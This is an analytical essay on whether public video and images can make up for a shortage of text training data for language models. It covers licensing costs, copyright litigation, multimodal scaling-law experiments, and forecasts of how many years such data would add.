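Licensing video is expensive mainly for a developer that wants it to replace the whole supply of text. Datasets of the size that developers disclose today would cost much less. The 3.5 to 7 billion seconds of video estimated for Cosmos 3 would cost $58 million to $117 million at $1 a minute, and up to $470 million at $4. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books would have bought 12.5 to 25 million hours of video at $1 to $2 a minute, at least six times the high estimate for Cosmos 3.

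These prices come from small deals and may not hold for trillions of seconds of video. Buyers paid for unpublished footage partly because competitors didn't have it, so video already online should be worth less to them. But an average YouTube video, about five minutes long, would earn its owner only $5 to $10, and finding that owner and checking the music rights could easily cost more. A platform could reduce this cost by selling one licence on behalf of all willing uploaders, but YouTube's setting only lets uploaders give permission and includes no way to pay them.

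Using the videos without permission may cost more than licensing them. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each download as a separate act, the damages for a million videos would be at least $200 million, compared with $5 million to $10 million for licences at the usual prices. No court has yet awarded damages in the YouTube training cases, so a developer that expects to win, or to settle cheaply, might still take the risk.

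### Whether the law reduces the supply

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of training data much. Individual authors would struggle to prove that a company had used their work and often couldn't afford to sue, while large publishers could sell licences. Epoch AI expected more damage to quality than to quantity, because books and reputable news outlets are the sources most likely to enforce their rights.

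Epoch AI made this argument about published text, which is spread across millions of sites. AITnews cites an MIT study that found owners had restricted AI training on about 25% of data from high-quality sources, and a separate count that found over 35% of the most popular websites blocked OpenAI's crawler. Neither figure measures video or speech, but they show that most web text can remain available when thousands of owners decide separately whether to restrict it. By contrast, a single change to YouTube's software could affect nearly all the public video that anyone has counted outside TikTok.

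The argument about small owners is also weaker for video. Three channel owners have sued seven large companies on behalf of everyone in their position, and their claims depend on how the companies obtained the videos rather than on what a model learned. Video is harder to license too, because YouTube controls the files but doesn't own most of the copyrights. The effect on quality could be the opposite of what Epoch AI expects for text, because documentaries and studio archives are among the easiest videos to license.

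Exclusive control may limit access to video more than copyright does. Google, ByteDance and Meta run most of the largest video platforms outside China, and all three train their own models, so they have little reason to supply rivals. Even companies that own a platform seem to want more video than it provides, since creators accuse both ByteDance and Meta of taking videos from YouTube.

| Who may use what | Public video (trillion seconds) | Text-equivalent tokens at 22 a second |
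|---|---|---|
| Google, with YouTube alone | 8.8 to 10 | 190T to 220T |
| An outside developer with licences for CuriosityStream's library and those of Versos AI's other partners | 0.013 | 0.3T |
| An outside developer, if 1% of YouTube were open to it | 0.09 to 0.1 | 2T |
| An outside developer, if courts allow it to download all public video | 10 to 30 | 220T to 660T |

All the figures in the table are for video before filtering. Epoch AI's view seems right for Google, and it would be right for other developers too if courts decided that anyone may download a public video for training. Otherwise, the lawful supply for a company without its own platform could be about 800 to 2,400 times smaller than the public stock. The early rulings on YouTube's protections favour the creators, but no federal appeals court has decided whether downloading a freely viewable video for AI training violates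 section 1201.

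## Whether video and images improve what text-trained models can do

Training on images and video may improve a model's ability to work with pictures and footage, to predict physical events such as where a rolling ball will stop, or to use language and reason in tasks that contain no pictures. Only gains in language and reasoning directly make up for missing text. For example, a model that has learned to read charts still needs just as much text to learn contract law.

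Forecasts that treat video as a substitute for text assume that it improves language and reasoning. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI concluded that finding data for the largest training runs of 2030 might be difficult but "should be surmountable" with synthetic and multimodal data (which includes images, video or sound). Experiments so far support only part of this assumption. Adding images or video to a fixed amount of text barely changes how well a small model predicts other text, though it seems to improve some kinds of spatial reasoning, even on text-only questions.

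### When two kinds of data compete

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended the Chinchilla formula to models trained on two kinds of data at once. They ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds, including text, code, images and speech, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and 5 to 100 billion tokens. Their formula is

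$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i|+|D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

N is the number of parameters, and D_i and D_j are the two datasets, each of which contributes half the tokens. The first fraction is the average loss of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C_ij is the most that shared information could reduce that loss. The last two terms are the loss added by learning both kinds together, and they shrink as the model and the datasets grow.

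The two kinds of data help each other when

$$C_{ij} > \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(|D_i|+|D_j|)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

If C_ij is smaller than the right-hand side, the two modalities compete, and the joint model does worse than two separate models would. A small model trained on speech and text has to divide its few parameters between sounds and spelling. A large model has enough parameters for both and can use what it learns about English from one to predict the other.

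The formula predicted that competition between speech and text would end at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data, and it did better than separate speech and text models. The prediction held, but speech consists largely of words, so images may behave differently. The formula also averages the loss over both kinds of data, so it can show a benefit when speech predictions improve a lot but text predictions get slightly worse.

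*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) examines models that learn from text and images together from the start, rather than language models that have images added later. The study covered 457 models, according to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026). Averaged over captions, illustrated documents and plain text, the models' loss fell with compute as C^−0.049, almost the same as the C^−0.048 of the text-only GPT-3. Multimodal training therefore scales about as well as text training, but the average doesn't show whether the images reduced the amount of text the models needed. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* adds that several studies mixed plain text into captioned images. This changes both the total amount of data and the mix, so it is hard to tell which change affected the loss.

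Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a formula that predicts the loss on each kind of data separately:

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[D_m\,\phi_m\,e^{\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

Here m is the kind of data the model predicts, D_m is the number of unique tokens of that kind, φ_m is the multiplier for repeating them, and h is each kind's share of the training tokens. A negative c_m means other data takes up model capacity. The coefficient v_{k→m} is positive if data of kind k helps with kind m and negative if it interferes.

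Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the formula to 268 training runs on text, images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens per run. Images interfered with text (coefficient −0.558). They calculate that adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens would cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. The capacity term also implies that the model predicts text as if it were about 4% smaller. Audio had no reliable effect on text.

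The minus sign is more reliable than the exact value. In three further runs, including one with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, eight of the formula's nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. By the same formula, making images a tenth of the training data should change the text loss by less than 1%, which is smaller than some of the prediction errors. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients depend on the tokenizers, the model design and the quality of the data.

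### Keeping the text fixed and adding pictures

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether visual data can replace text by keeping the text fixed and adding video. They trained models from scratch on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with about 520 billion tokens of uncaptioned video sampled at one frame a second. Their standard model has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for each token.

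The comparison used perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. The model trained with video did slightly better than the text-only model on web text similar to the training text, and slightly worse on a private collection of notes that differed more from it. Doubling the training data by adding video therefore had little effect on language performance.

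This is hard to reconcile with the interference that Khandelwal and colleagues found. With equal amounts of text and images, their coefficients imply that the effective amount of text falls by 24% and the effective model size by 21%. Differences in model design may explain the disagreement. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, which hold many of a model's parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues used a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many small sub-networks process each token. They found that text, images and audio all used the same sub-networks and so competed for the same parameters.

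Captions may explain some of the disagreement too. When Tong and colleagues added web images with captions instead of raw video, they got the worst text perplexity of all their mixtures. Captions are written differently from ordinary prose, and the sets that differed most from the main text harmed text performance most. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that language scores fell slightly when up to 200 billion tokens of captioned stock photographs were added to a fixed 50 billion text tokens. It also attributes the decline largely to the text in the captions. Training the model to generate images from the same collection had a neutral effect on language.

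In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of pictures from that of captions. They trained six pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received blank padding in their place. Both had the same captions, data order and settings. The models ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token).

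The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. At the same size and compute, the two models' losses on plain text never differed by more than 0.13%, and the average difference was close to zero. Their average scores on 15 language tests were also nearly the same. But the pictures did help the models predict the text that accompanied them. Without the pictures, the loss on that text was about 3% higher in the smallest runs and 8% higher in the largest.

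### Spatial reasoning in words

Spatial reasoning was the exception. Wu and colleagues gave their models 15 tests that describe arrangements of objects only in words. The largest model scored 44.3% when trained with pictures and 39.9% when trained with blanks.

The clearest gains were in finding objects, following routes and planning moves. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, the model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of the problems, and the one trained without them solved 21.0%. On tower-building problems with 5 to 12 blocks, the scores were 16.6% and 13.0%. These tasks require a model to keep track of positions as they change, which it could plausibly learn from pictures, but the experiment doesn't show why the scores improved. The gains in geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense were less consistent.

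The size of the effect is uncertain. The model trained with pictures did better at five of the six model sizes, but the gap was 3.6 points for a model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points for two larger ones, and 4.4 points for the largest. While the largest model was training, the gap averaged about 2 points, so the final 4.4-point gap may overstate the effect. It is unclear from the study whether runs with different random seeds would give the same gaps.

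Language also improves vision more reliably than vision improves language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text to a fixed 50 billion tokens of image data improved every kind of visual understanding the researchers tested, and even helped the model generate images without a text prompt. A shortage of text would therefore limit a model's vision as well as its language, even if the developer had plenty of images.

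### Giving a finished language model raw video

Developers who already have a good language model may prefer to continue training it instead of starting again. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*. They trained it on 64.4 billion visual tokens from 7 million uncaptioned YouTube clips. The model had to predict the next piece of each frame as a list of numbers. They then trained it on example questions and answers, a step called instruction tuning, using 3.9 million images. The comparison model received the same instruction tuning but no video.

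After the model was trained on YouTube video, its average score rose from 49.7% to 52.6% on four video tests, from 48.7% to 53.8% on ten image tests, and from 48.0% to 48.9% on 14 text tests. Its chart-reading score rose by 8.2 points, which is surprising given that it was trained on YouTube video.

The small text gain comes mostly from less forgetting. Instruction tuning on images made the comparison model much worse than the original Qwen at mathematics and multi-step reasoning. It lost 23.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the model trained on video lost 18.6. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the comparison model lost 15.0 points and the video-trained model lost 9.5. These two differences, and a smaller one on a second mathematics test, account for about 0.8 of the 0.9-point gain in the average. Hwang and colleagues suggest that training on video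 had already adapted the model to visual tokens, so instruction tuning had to change it less.

No comparison model received an equal amount of extra text, so the experiment can't show whether 64 billion tokens of video are better or worse than 64 billion tokens of text, or than a much smaller amount of text mixed into the instruction tuning. Hwang and colleagues mention that other developers have used added text to reduce the same forgetting.

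The image and video gains also appeared within the first 30% of training and then levelled off. The clips have 16 frames taken five seconds apart, so 30% of them cover about 170 million seconds, or roughly 1/60,000 of the low estimate for public video. A huge stock of video is of little use to a model that stops improving this soon, though a larger model would probably learn from more footage before levelling off.

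A model trained to predict a caption of the next frame had similar image and video scores to one trained to predict the frame itself, but its text average was 1.5 points lower. This fits evidence from models trained from scratch that captions harm language performance more than pictures do. Leaving out captions would also save money for anyone with a large video archive, because captioning is one of the most expensive steps in preparing video.

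### What video does for vision and physical prediction

The evidence is much stronger for tasks that involve pictures. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They trained others on only 20 billion tokens of these questions, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All of these models did better than the first, including the one that received video without captions.

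Video also helped models predict the results of movement. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command, had it predict the next view, and used these predictions to plan routes. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of robot recordings produced more accurate routes than doubling the robot recordings or adding text or captioned images. With a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance was competitive even when only 1% came from robot recordings.

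Video models can learn a good deal about movement without any text. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, and it scores 77.3% on the action test that *VidaForge* also used. Tong and colleagues point out that planning systems built on models like these have still needed recordings of the specific task.

None of this is evidence that what these models learn transfers to language tasks. A model could predict perfectly how a cup will fall and be no better at explaining why its owner is upset that it fell. Similarly, a video generator that draws the correct route through a maze has learned something about mazes, but a language model benefits only if training on the same video helps it solve mazes described in words.

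### How much data vision needs

Published estimates disagree on whether a model's need for visual data grows faster than its need for text as the model gets larger. If it does, developers could use up the stock of video sooner than its size suggests. The estimates express the optimal amount of data as a power of training compute C, so a higher exponent means the need for data grows faster.

| Study | Exponent for text | Exponent for visual data | What the model predicts from visual data |
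|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, standard model | 0.53 | 0.63 | Images |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Images |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | Images and captions |
| Shukor and colleagues, as listed by Khandelwal and colleagues | Not listed | 0.47 | Only text |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), by the team behind *More Than Seeing* | About 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Only text |

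According to the scaling exponents for Tong and colleagues' standard model, a training run with 100 times the compute needs 18 times as much visual data but only 11.5 times as much text. They calculate that the ratio of visual data to text would have to be 51 times as high for a model with a trillion parameters as for one with 1 billion. With Khandelwal and colleagues' exponents, the ratio would stay the same.

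The studies may disagree because they set different tasks. The highest exponents come from models that generated whole images, and the lowest from models that predicted only the text accompanying images. An image of a texture or a crowd contains far more detail than a caption describes. A developer building a video generator may therefore need far more visual data than one building a chatbot that understands photographs. The models' designs also differ, so the table doesn't prove this explanation.

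Repeating visual data is less useful than repeating text. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over image data is worth 63% as much as fresh data, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. Repetition can therefore make a set of images worth at most a fresh set twice its size. For text, Villalobos and colleagues used a multiplier of three to five. The limit for audio is about 2.8. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may be too strict for standard models, because they come from mixtures of experts, which also tolerate repeated text less well. The image limit hasn't been checked on long videos.

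### Does video repeat what text already says?

One explanation for the weak effect on language is that text already describes much of what video shows. People have often written that glass breaks, that water runs downhill and that a cup belongs on its base, so a model trained on that text may learn few new facts from video of the same things.

Several results fit this explanation. In *More Than Seeing*, models given blanks instead of pictures improved from 15.1% to 39.9% on spatial reasoning as they grew, so most of that ability came from text. Video also did little to improve physical common sense. On PIQA, a written test about sensible ways to do everyday tasks, Hwang and colleagues' model scored 72.2% with video training and 72.3% without. PIQA is one of the tests where a gain should appear if video taught practical facts missing from books and websites.

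The usual reply is that writers leave out what their readers can see or already know how to do. A recipe may tell the cook to knead dough until it is smooth without describing the hand movements, their speed or the dough's resistance. Written accounts of a street rarely give the position of every parked car. Video could record motion, layout and unspoken skill better than prose does.

For motion, ordinary video improved route planning more than text did, and pictures helped models follow routes described in words. For layout, *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared continued training of existing models on images of scientific documents with continued training on text extracted from the same pages. The page images led to better scientific reasoning, especially where figures, equations, tables and layout carried most of the information,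 so text extraction evidently loses something useful. Developers already have these documents, so training on page images is a way to get more out of the text supply. The result is little evidence about the value of footage of streets and kitchens.

These experiments don't test whether models can learn skills from video that people rarely put into words. Hwang and colleagues' largest video gain, 4.8 points, was on a test with first-person footage of everyday activities, but the model had access to the footage while it answered. A better test would be to ask a model in writing why a repair went wrong, using a mistake that repair videos often show and manuals rarely mention. If a model trained on those videos did better than one trained on their transcripts, it would have learned something from the images that the transcripts left out.

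### Measuring the exchange rate

Exchange rates based on compression don't measure how much a language model learns from a picture, but an experiment can. A developer first trains a model on D₀ text tokens plus V seconds of video and records its score on a task. It then trains models of the same size on increasing amounts of text alone until one reaches the same score, at D₁ tokens. The exchange rate is

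$$r = \frac{D_1 - D_0}{V}$$

r is zero if the video has no effect and negative if it makes the model worse. The result applies only to the task, model size and amount of text used in the experiment. For image data, V can be the number of images or image tokens instead of seconds.

None of these studies ran this full comparison for video, but their results allow rough estimates. We can infer the amount of video in Tong and colleagues' experiment from its 520 billion video tokens. The same image encoder produces 256 tokens per frame in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*. At that rate and one frame a second, the tokens cover about 2 billion seconds of video.

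If each second of video were equivalent to 290 text tokens, the video would have added the equivalent of about 590 billion tokens, more than doubling the text. The Chinchilla formula predicts that this would lower perplexity by about 4%. Tong and colleagues found only a slight improvement on familiar text and a slight decline on unfamiliar text, so 290 is probably far too high for language. At 22 tokens a second, the predicted improvement is only 0.5%. Khandelwal and colleagues found that changing a run's random seed could change its loss by up to 0.3%, or about 0.8% in perplexity at this level of loss. The experiment therefore can't distinguish 22 tokens a second from zero.

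The stock-photograph experiment is a harder test of the rate of 22, because it added four times as many image tokens as text tokens. If each photograph were worth 22 text tokens, perplexity should have fallen by 2% to 3%, even allowing for some repetition, but it rose slightly. The captions may have hidden a small benefit from the pictures, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a rate based on image compression also applies to language.

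In a July study by Wu and colleagues, adding multimodal data reduced the amount of text needed in training, but the saving probably came from the words in that data rather than the pictures. They added up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents to 250 billion tokens of text. To reach the same text loss as text-only training, the multimodal runs needed 5% to 10% less compute on text but 4.7% to 16.9% more compute in total. Under their fitted split between model size and data, this corresponds to about 0.1 to 0.2 text tokens saved per multimodal token. Those multimodal tokens include captions and the words in the documents, and replacing the pictures with blanks in *More Than Seeing* made no difference to the text loss.

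Each multimodal token is worth much more text for spatial reasoning. Without pictures, the largest model in *More Than Seeing* gained about 5 points on the spatial tests each time its training data doubled. At that pace, the final 4.4-point gap between training with and without pictures is equivalent to about 200 billion more text tokens, or 2.7 for each of the 75 billion multimodal tokens. Using the average gap of about 2 points instead, each multimodal token is worth close to one text token.

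| Measured on | Text tokens per added visual or multimodal token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with captioned images | About −0.5 | Fitted formula, Khandelwal and colleagues |
| Plain text, with captioned images and illustrated documents | 0.1 to 0.2 | Derived from Wu and colleagues, July; includes the accompanying words |
| Plain text, pictures only | About 0 | Pictures compared with blanks, Wu and colleagues, October |
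| Plain text, raw video | About 0 | Tong and colleagues; too little video to detect a small benefit |
| Spatial reasoning in words | About 1 to 3 | Derived from Wu and colleagues, October |

These rates are per visual token, and one image can take hundreds of tokens, so they can't be compared directly with the figure of 22 text tokens per image. Their signs are more informative than their exact values. For general language, the measured value of pictures is close to zero or negative, so transcripts are still the only part of a video with a well-founded value as a replacement for text. For tasks that involve tracking objects and positions, pictures may be worth more than the same number of text tokens.

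All the models here are small, and larger ones could learn more from the same footage. Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula allows for types of data that compete at a small scale to help each other at a larger one, as happened with speech. A better measurement for video would need only a small fraction of the computation Tong and colleagues used. If a second of video is worth 22 text tokens, adding about 440 million seconds (110 billion tokens at one frame a second) to only 50 billion text tokens should lower perplexity by 2%, a change large enough to detect with a few repeated runs.

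## How many years non-text data would add

For a model that mainly needs language, public video would probably postpone the shortage of text by weeks. The estimate ranges from about two hours under the least favourable assumptions to a little over three years under the most favourable. Published forecasts are more optimistic, largely because they include private photographs, keep more of the footage after filtering, and assume that a language model learns as much from a picture as its compressed size suggests.

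### From a larger stock to a later date

The delay follows from the formula for the data runway, ln(S/D₀)/ln g, where S is the effective stock, D₀ the largest dataset in use and g the yearly growth in data use. If new sources make the stock k times as large, the runway lengthens by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(kS/D_0)}{\ln g} - \frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

S and D₀ both cancel out, so a mistake about the size of today's datasets changes the date of the shortage but not how many years video delays it.

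| Yearly growth in data use (g) | Stock doubles | Stock triples | Tenfold stock | Fortyfold stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 2.24 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues used the rate of 2.4, which is the historical growth rate of datasets. The rate of 2 is compute-optimal if compute grows fourfold a year. The other three rates come from newer estimates.

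Villalobos and colleagues expected private text to bring the total to 3,000T and add a year and a half, which roughly matches the formula. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the formula gives 1.3 years if that total is three times the stock without private text, and 2.0 years if the starting stock is the 510T on the indexed web, about a sixth of the total.

New uploads lengthen the delay only slightly. If the whole stock grows by 7% a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for public text, the growth rate in the formula becomes 2.4/1.07, and doubling the stock adds 0.86 years instead of 0.79.

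### The 2022 forecast for images

In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers of image models would run out of vision data between 2030 and 2060. The forecast doesn't show how long images could replace text, because it covers image models and counts images rather than tokens.

One estimate of the stock is 8 to 23 trillion images, growing about 8% a year, while the largest training set had 3 billion. If image datasets kept growing as they had in the past, the median date for using up the stock would be 2046. A projection based on available compute gave 2039. The estimate of the stock included pictures that people share privately. One part of it started from the 3.2 billion pictures shared each day in 2015 on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook, and counted each usable second of YouTube video as another image.

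Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives a median stock of 4.36 trillion images, which is below the bottom of its own 90% interval. The 2046 date is also earlier than the stated growth rates imply. Even at the fastest rate given, 31% a year, a dataset of 3 billion images would take until about 2060 to reach the size of a stock that starts at 4.36 trillion and grows by 8% a year. The projection presumably allowed for faster growth, since Villalobos and colleagues warned that a few unusually large recent datasets might signal a new trend.

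Image datasets did grow much faster. By 2025, Google had trained models on 100 billion image-text pairs, 33 times the 2022 record. Crawlers can reach only about 100 billion images on the open web, so a developer that relies on crawling may already be close to the limit, decades earlier than the median forecast.

### The 2024 totals

The 2024 version of the paper converts everything into text tokens and lists 300T for images and 1,350T for video. The video figure starts from 500 hours uploaded to YouTube per minute, or 0.946 trillion seconds a year, which gives 9.46 trillion seconds over ten years. Dividing by YouTube's 7% share of web traffic gives 135 trillion seconds for the whole web.

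Converting 135 trillion seconds to 1,350 trillion tokens implies a rate of 10 tokens per second, but the paper's stated rate is 30, which would give about 4,050 trillion. The same mistake appears one step earlier, where ten years of YouTube uploads are converted to 100 trillion tokens instead of nearly 300 trillion.

Correcting this triples the estimate for video but adds only about one year to the delay. With the published figures, images and video increase the stock from 510T tokens of text to 4.2 times that size, which gives a delay of 1.6 years at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. At 30 tokens per second of video, the stock becomes 9.5 times as large as text alone, and the delay is 2.6 years.

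Dividing by the share of traffic distorts the total more. Without that step, YouTube's 9.46 trillion seconds of video come to 284 trillion tokens, at 30 tokens per second. Adding that and the 300 trillion tokens for images roughly doubles the stock compared with text alone, which adds 0.9 years. All of these delays depend on developers being able to keep as large a share of the video as of the text and repeat it as often.

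### Doubling or tripling

Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that there were 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that makes 440T tokens, which Epoch AI gives as roughly 400T. Audio adds another 50T to 100T. Adding about 500T tokens of text brings the total to 990T to 1,040T, or about twice the text alone.

Epoch AI's summary describes multimodal data as "plausibly tripling" the supply. The main text suggests that images and video might each contribute as much as text, allowing training runs ten times larger. These statements are consistent because compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of the data, and tripling the data allows a run nine times larger. But both conflict with the 22-token rate, at which images and video contribute 220T tokens each, less than half as much as text. Together they would less than double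 the data, and even doubling it would allow only a fourfold increase in compute.

If data use grows 2.4x per year, tripling the data stock instead of doubling it adds less than six months. The full range of token estimates matters much more. Epoch AI gives this range as 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in one place and 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion in another, but both times says it would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The second token range fits those compute figures better, so the first is probably a rounded version.

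Epoch AI illustrates how the total could reach the high end:

| Step | Running total (quadrillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| High estimate of text on the indexed web | 2 |
| Add 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each | 6 |
| Double the stock by 2030 | 12 |
| Remove 80% in quality filtering | 2.4 |
| Train for ten epochs | 24 |

The result is 24 quadrillion, which Epoch AI rounds to about 20 quadrillion. With Epoch AI's central values, the same calculation gives about 1.4 quadrillion, because the stock of text and visual data starts at 940 trillion and grows 50% by 2030. Filtering and repetition don't change the total, since Epoch AI assumes that developers keep a fifth of the data and use it five times.

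Two assumptions account for most of the gap between 1.4 and 24 quadrillion tokens. Raising the rate from 22 to 100 tokens makes the central total 2.7 times as large, and raising the stock of text from 500T to 2,000T makes it 2.6 times as large. Training for ten epochs instead of five doubles the total. Doubling the number of images and seconds adds only 47%.

Assuming ten epochs is the weakest step, because the calculation counts the tenth pass as equal to the first. If repeated text has half the value of fresh text, ten epochs of it are worth only 5.5 times the unique data. At that rate, the total would fall to 13 quadrillion, and images seem to lose value even faster when repeated. However, 100 tokens is well below the top of Epoch AI's range for visual data, and using 290 tokens would raise the total to 54 quadrillion.

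The low end for all kinds of data, 400T tokens, is below the 500T Epoch AI gives for text alone because the 400T is the bottom of an 80% interval, while the 500T is a central estimate. Epoch AI puts the chance of a total below 400T at about one in ten. Its simulation repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain quantity and combined them. The draws for text, images and video were correlated, so a small stock of text tended to come with a small stock of video. If the web held only 250T tokens of text, that text grew by half before 2030, and images and video added nothing, the total would be 375T.

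### How much data a 2030 training run needs

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if compute kept growing about fourfold a year. The compute-optimal amount of data for that run is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 2\times10^{29}}{6}} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{14}$$

or about 820T tokens, for a model with 41 trillion parameters. The 500T tokens of text would be enough for 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Doubling the stock to 1,000T raises the limit to 3 × 10²⁹, so it would cover the 2030 run. If data use doubled every year, the surplus would last only three and a half months more.

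Text alone might almost be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the text stock at 500 trillion tokens. With 50% growth by 2030, it would reach 750 trillion, enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But Epoch AI's other estimate, of the effective text stock, is 300 trillion tokens. With the same growth, that would reach 450 trillion, and developers would need 1.8 times that much data for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

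### Smaller models and sparse models

If developers overtrain a model, using m times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio of 20, the data requirement is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,m\,C}{6}}$$

The amount of data needed therefore grows with the square root of m, the overtraining factor. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.24 times as much data, which more than cancels the benefit of doubling the stock.

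To estimate how far developers might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that sells its model's output and maximizes profit from a fixed budget for training and running the model. A smaller model lets the company charge less and attract more customers, but it needs more training data to reach the same quality. The best choice depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Under some assumptions, it was nearly compute-optimal training, and under others, fivefold overtraining. In one scenario, it was about hundredfold overtraining for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes ten times as much data as compute-optimal training.

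Sparse models can increase the data requirement in a similar way. In a mixture of experts, training compute depends only on the active parameters. If the right amount of data depends on all the parameters, and only a tenth are active, then m is 10 in the formula above. Epoch AI estimated that typical sparse models could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less. It left this out of its forecast because researchers don't understand the scaling of sparse models well, and such models may need less data than this rule implies.

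| Model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 820T |
| Overtrained fivefold | 1,830T |
| Sparse, with a tenth of its parameters active | 2,580T |
| As many tokens per parameter as Llama 3 (214) | 2,670T |

Fivefold overtraining is realistic for a very large model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed in April 2025, has the most training compute of any model in Epoch AI's dataset table, with 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30T tokens. Dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 290 billion active parameters, or 104 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, even a tripled stock of 1,500T tokens would not be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

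Developers could instead keep enlarging models while holding the training data at 300T tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years. Doubling the stock of data would add only about ten months, so a developer with plenty of chips might choose to train a larger model rather than acquire video data.

### What the newer growth rates change

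Epoch AI's newer estimate is that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, the compute-optimal amount of data grows by a factor of √5, or 2.24, a year. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029 instead of 2030. An undisclosed larger run would make the date even earlier.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025. A thousand times Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a compute-optimal run of that size needs 1,290 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal runs would exhaust a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens around the middle of 2029, compared with the summer of 2028 for 500 trillion tokens of text.

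Datasets have grown faster than the compute-optimal rule requires. Epoch AI gives two recent growth rates, 2.7 and 3.7 times a year, and the lower seems the better guide to the next few years. In the dataset table, the largest datasets grew about 2.6 times a year, from GPT-4's 4.9T tokens in March 2023 to Qwen3's 36T in April 2025. At the higher rate, if compute grows fivefold a year, the number of tokens per parameter would rise 2.7 times a year, or about 150-fold in five years. Developers are unlikely to overtrain models that much.

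Demand for human-made data could also grow more slowly if developers spend more compute on reasoning training. If demand grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, doubling the stock would add 1.7 years. Slower growth would make every extra source last longer, but it would also postpone the text shortage that makes video attractive.

### A low, a middle and a high case

The following cases estimate how much public video adds for a developer that wants better language and reasoning. Video contributes through its words and its pictures, so the added effective stock is

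$$A = V a\,(4\,w\,y_w + 2\,p\,\tau\,y_p)$$

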